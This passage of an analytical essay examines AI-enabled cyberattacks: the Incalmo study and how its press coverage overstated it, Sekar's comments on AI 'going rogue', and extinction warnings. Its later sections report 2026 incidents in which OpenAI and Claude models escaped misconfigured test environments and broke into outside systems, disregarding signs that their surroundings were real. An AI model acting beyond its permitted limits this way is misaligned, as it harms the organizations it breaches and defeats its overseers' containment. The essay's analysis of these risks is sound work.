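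Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disagrees about the near term. In *Deception and Detection*, an October 2026 seminar of the MIT Security Studies Program, he argued that AI already helps defenders more than attackers. In his view, AI models are good at recognizing patterns, which defenders need, but struggle with the creativity and deception that attackers need to stay hidden.

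The part of the argument about creativity looks weaker since AISI's December tests, in which OpenAI's models built their own tools and broke into a well-secured network. But nobody was defending that network, so the tests didn't show whether the models could stay hidden from a security team. Barnes's results count against the other part, because recognizing an attack is only part of defending against it.

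The National Academies' view fits the evidence better for now. An AI system that often fails is still useful to attackers, because a failed attempt does them little harm, but a hospital can't use an automated defender that often shuts down the wrong machine. This supports Bauer and Sekar's call for research into autonomous defense, and it is also a reason not to deploy such systems widely until they make fewer mistakes.

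It also means research alone won't protect many organizations soon. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports defensive automation but predicts that automated attacks will exploit years of underinvestment in security and backlogs of unfixed flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, urges Congress to fund security work by small businesses and infrastructure operators, including local utilities. Money to fix known flaws would probably help a small water company sooner than a national research strategy would.

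## The 2026 interview and caution about alarming claims

In September 2026, CBS Pittsburgh interviewed Sekar about warnings that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News headlined the interview 'Risk of AI "going rogue is very real," but dire warnings are misplaced'. The interview appears to be his only public comment on whether AI might escape human control.

CBS put "going rogue is very real" in quotation marks, so those are presumably Sekar's own words. The rest is CBS's paraphrase. Neither CBS's page nor Carnegie Mellon University's list of Sekar's media appearances gives his reasons or recommendations in writing.

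The headline could mean several things. To a security researcher, a rogue AI system may simply be one that acts without its operators' authorization, such as by entering a computer it was supposed to leave alone, which is far less than a takeover. "Misplaced" is also ambiguous, since Sekar may have meant that the warnings are exaggerated, that they concern the wrong danger, or that a slowdown is the wrong remedy. The last reading would fit the policy brief, in which Bauer and Sekar ask for research into autonomous defense rather than a pause, but it is a guess.

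The headline does fit the way Sekar has answered other alarming questions. In another CBS News story, he said a hacker could "in theory" copy fingerprints from photos on social media, but would need to be "fairly determined" and would probably choose a "high-value target".

### The warnings from AI companies

Fears of human extinction surged in the week before the interview, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces much of the alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at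 more than 10%.

Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI development, with more outside observers. He also warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

These warnings deserve some weight because people inside AI companies can see unreleased models and internal test results that outside academics usually can't, and because Coxon gave up a job before speaking out. But Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and no experiment could measure such a probability directly.

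The Associated Press's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes the dispute as a revival of an old debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control. Sekar's research addresses only the part of that debate about whether an AI system could spread through computer networks, so his expertise supports the first half of the CBS headline better than the second.

Even a small chance of extinction would justify a lot of precaution. To show that the warnings are misplaced, Sekar would need to argue that the chance is negligible, that the proposed precautions wouldn't reduce it, or that their downsides would outweigh their benefits. The headline includes no such argument. Franzen reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that people using AI to hurt others are a bigger worry. That is a good reason to work on misuse, but it doesn't show that losing control of AI is unlikely.

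Three weeks before the interview, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had issued a narrower warning in an open letter, according to Crellin (2026) in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. They described a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common and sophisticated within months. They also urged leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

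Sekar probably wasn't dismissing that warning, since he made similar remarks in the Amazon announcement the same week as the interview. The companies' prediction has also been accurate so far. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### How the university announced the attack study

Sekar's own group had been the subject of alarming headlines a year earlier, the first from its own university. In July 2025, Carnegie Mellon University announced that its researchers had shown that LLMs could plan and execute "Real-World Cyberattacks", and wrote in the opening sentence that the models could do this on "enterprise-grade network environments without human intervention".

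The team ran the attacks on simulated networks it had built, so they were not real-world attacks in the ordinary sense. The release stated further down that the copy of the Equifax breach took place in a "controlled research environment", but a reader who stopped at the headline wouldn't have known this.

The phrase "without human intervention" is easier to defend, because nobody chose or approved the model's steps during an attack, although people had written the software that carried them out. The release did explain how the work was divided between the model and this software.

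It didn't mention that the attacks used only publicly known flaws or that nobody was defending the networks. The November 2025 version of *Incalmo* states both limits and lists features for evading detection as future work. A security team, or even an automatic block on suspicious connections, might have stopped some of the successful attacks, but the study can't show how many.

The use of known flaws is less reassuring because, as Singer, Sekar and their coauthors point out, real attackers often rely on them. This limit makes the results much less worrying for a company that installs patches promptly, but only slightly less worrying for one with a long backlog of patches.

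Two features of the test networks probably also raised Incalmo's success rate. In the 30 computer-generated networks, any link between two parts of the network let all traffic through, whereas companies often use firewalls to restrict such traffic. The team also made 30% of the computers in the inner parts of each network into targets, and Incalmo needed only one to succeed. The team describes the networks as its best effort based on public sources.

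Anthropic had published a more careful account a month before the university's release. In the first sentence, Anthropic specified that LLMs could succeed in these attacks "when equipped with a novel toolkit", and it called the result "one pathway" by which LLMs could make complex attacks easier. Anthropic had its own reasons to publicize the work, so the university could have used similar wording without making the study sound unimportant.

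### Whether Singer's caveats reached readers

Singer's claims were more cautious than the release's headline. In the release, he called the scenarios "constrained and controlled". In comments that HSToday published, he said the system "only works under specific conditions" and that the team did not have something that could "just autonomously attack the internet".

HSToday put this caveat near the end of its article, which opened by saying that LLMs could carry out attacks in "real-world enterprise environments". TechRadar's *AI LLMs are now so clever that they can independently plan* also put the caveat near the end, and its full headline included the writer's fear that things would only get worse.

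Other stories left out Singer's warning about the system's limits. Security Boulevard's *And Now, LLMs Don't Need Human Intervention* (2025), for example, quoted only his surprise at how well it worked. The story also quoted Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, who said the researchers had given the LLM better tools and clearer instructions rather than making it smarter. She expected government-backed hackers to adopt the approach within 6 to 12 months.

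Ynetnews' *AI models can orchestrate sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, study finds* didn't mention Singer and attributed its quotations to unnamed researchers. It noted that the experiment took place in a "controlled setting", then called the implications "alarming".

CIO Dive gave the most careful account of the five. When it asked Singer whether modern defenses could stop such an attack, he said this was unclear. His biggest concern was how quickly and cheaply someone could carry one out.

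The networks in the study had no defenders, which may be its most important limitation for a company judging its own risk, but none of the five stories mentioned this. TechRadar and Ynetnews even suggested that these attacks might challenge antivirus programs and endpoint protection (software that watches individual computers for signs of attack), though the study hadn't tested Incalmo against either.

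Sekar appears to have made no public statement about how the university or the press presented the study. *Incalmo*, which he coauthored, does state the study's limits. He has also joined Bauer and their colleague Larry Pileggi in calling for accurate research, rather than accurate news coverage, on threats to the power grid. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they want threat assessments to match attackers' "realistic capabilities".

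### AI models that entered real systems

Singer's reassurance was accurate for the prototype he described in 2025, but it is no longer a good guide to what AI systems can do. AISI's December 2026 tests showed that newer models could break into a much harder simulated network without a system like Incalmo, and by then AI models had also entered real networks.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said in a report the following month that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Crellin reported that by late August, AI models had escaped their test environments and breached several organizations.

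Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

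These cases show the weakness of relying on a test being "constrained and controlled". The people running a test have to isolate it from the outside world, and they can make mistakes. Incalmo's short list of tasks limited what its planner could do if something went wrong, but a model that can write its own tools has many more ways to get past a weak barrier.

The incidents also support the claim that the risk of AI going rogue is "very real", at least if "going rogue" only means that a model acts outside its permitted limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents before the CBS interview, so Sekar may have had them in mind.

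The incidents are much weaker evidence for the direst warnings. In Anthropic's cases, the models were carrying out tasks testers had given them, and breaking into a few organizations is far less serious than taking over the internet. But some people who fear extinction worry about exactly this behavior, in which a capable system pursues an assigned goal and disregards signs that it should stop. The incidents make the warnings harder to dismiss than they were in 2025, though they don't show that such behavior would become catastrophic in a more capable model.

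### The scientists' letter on containment

In October 2026, 420 scientists responded to these incidents in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. Bauer and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio both signed it, but Bauer's signature is not evidence of Sekar's opinion.

The signatories say people could see the incidents either as a failure of AI alignment or as a lapse in ordinary security practice, and they call for work on both problems. They expect that without immediate changes there will be more incidents, with far greater damage to critical infrastructure. They don't mention extinction, and a reader can accept their case without deciding whether Hubinger or Sekar is right about that risk.

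The signatories first recommend that organizations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks immediately adopt much stronger containment. At first, this would mean disconnecting such models from the internet by default, or airgapping them. The signatories also want an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving models more access, and to track containment failures. Organizations would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

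The Canadian Press headline *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) accurately summarized the main warning. The Reuters headline *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) slightly overstated the letter's proposal. The signatories asked for a body that would standardize good practice and record failures, but they didn't propose giving it enforcement powers. That is a gap in the proposal, because the companies with the most embarrassing failures would have the strongest reason not to report them.

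Airgapping would have prevented models from reaching outside organizations over the internet, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do. But it conflicts with some of the uses that Bauer and Sekar hope for, because an LLM that tests or defends a company's working network usually has to run on internet-connected computers. The letter calls for standards for such access because some models will need it. Until those standards exist, a company that followed the letter strictly would have to test its defenses on an isolated copy of its network, which many small organizations couldn't afford to build.
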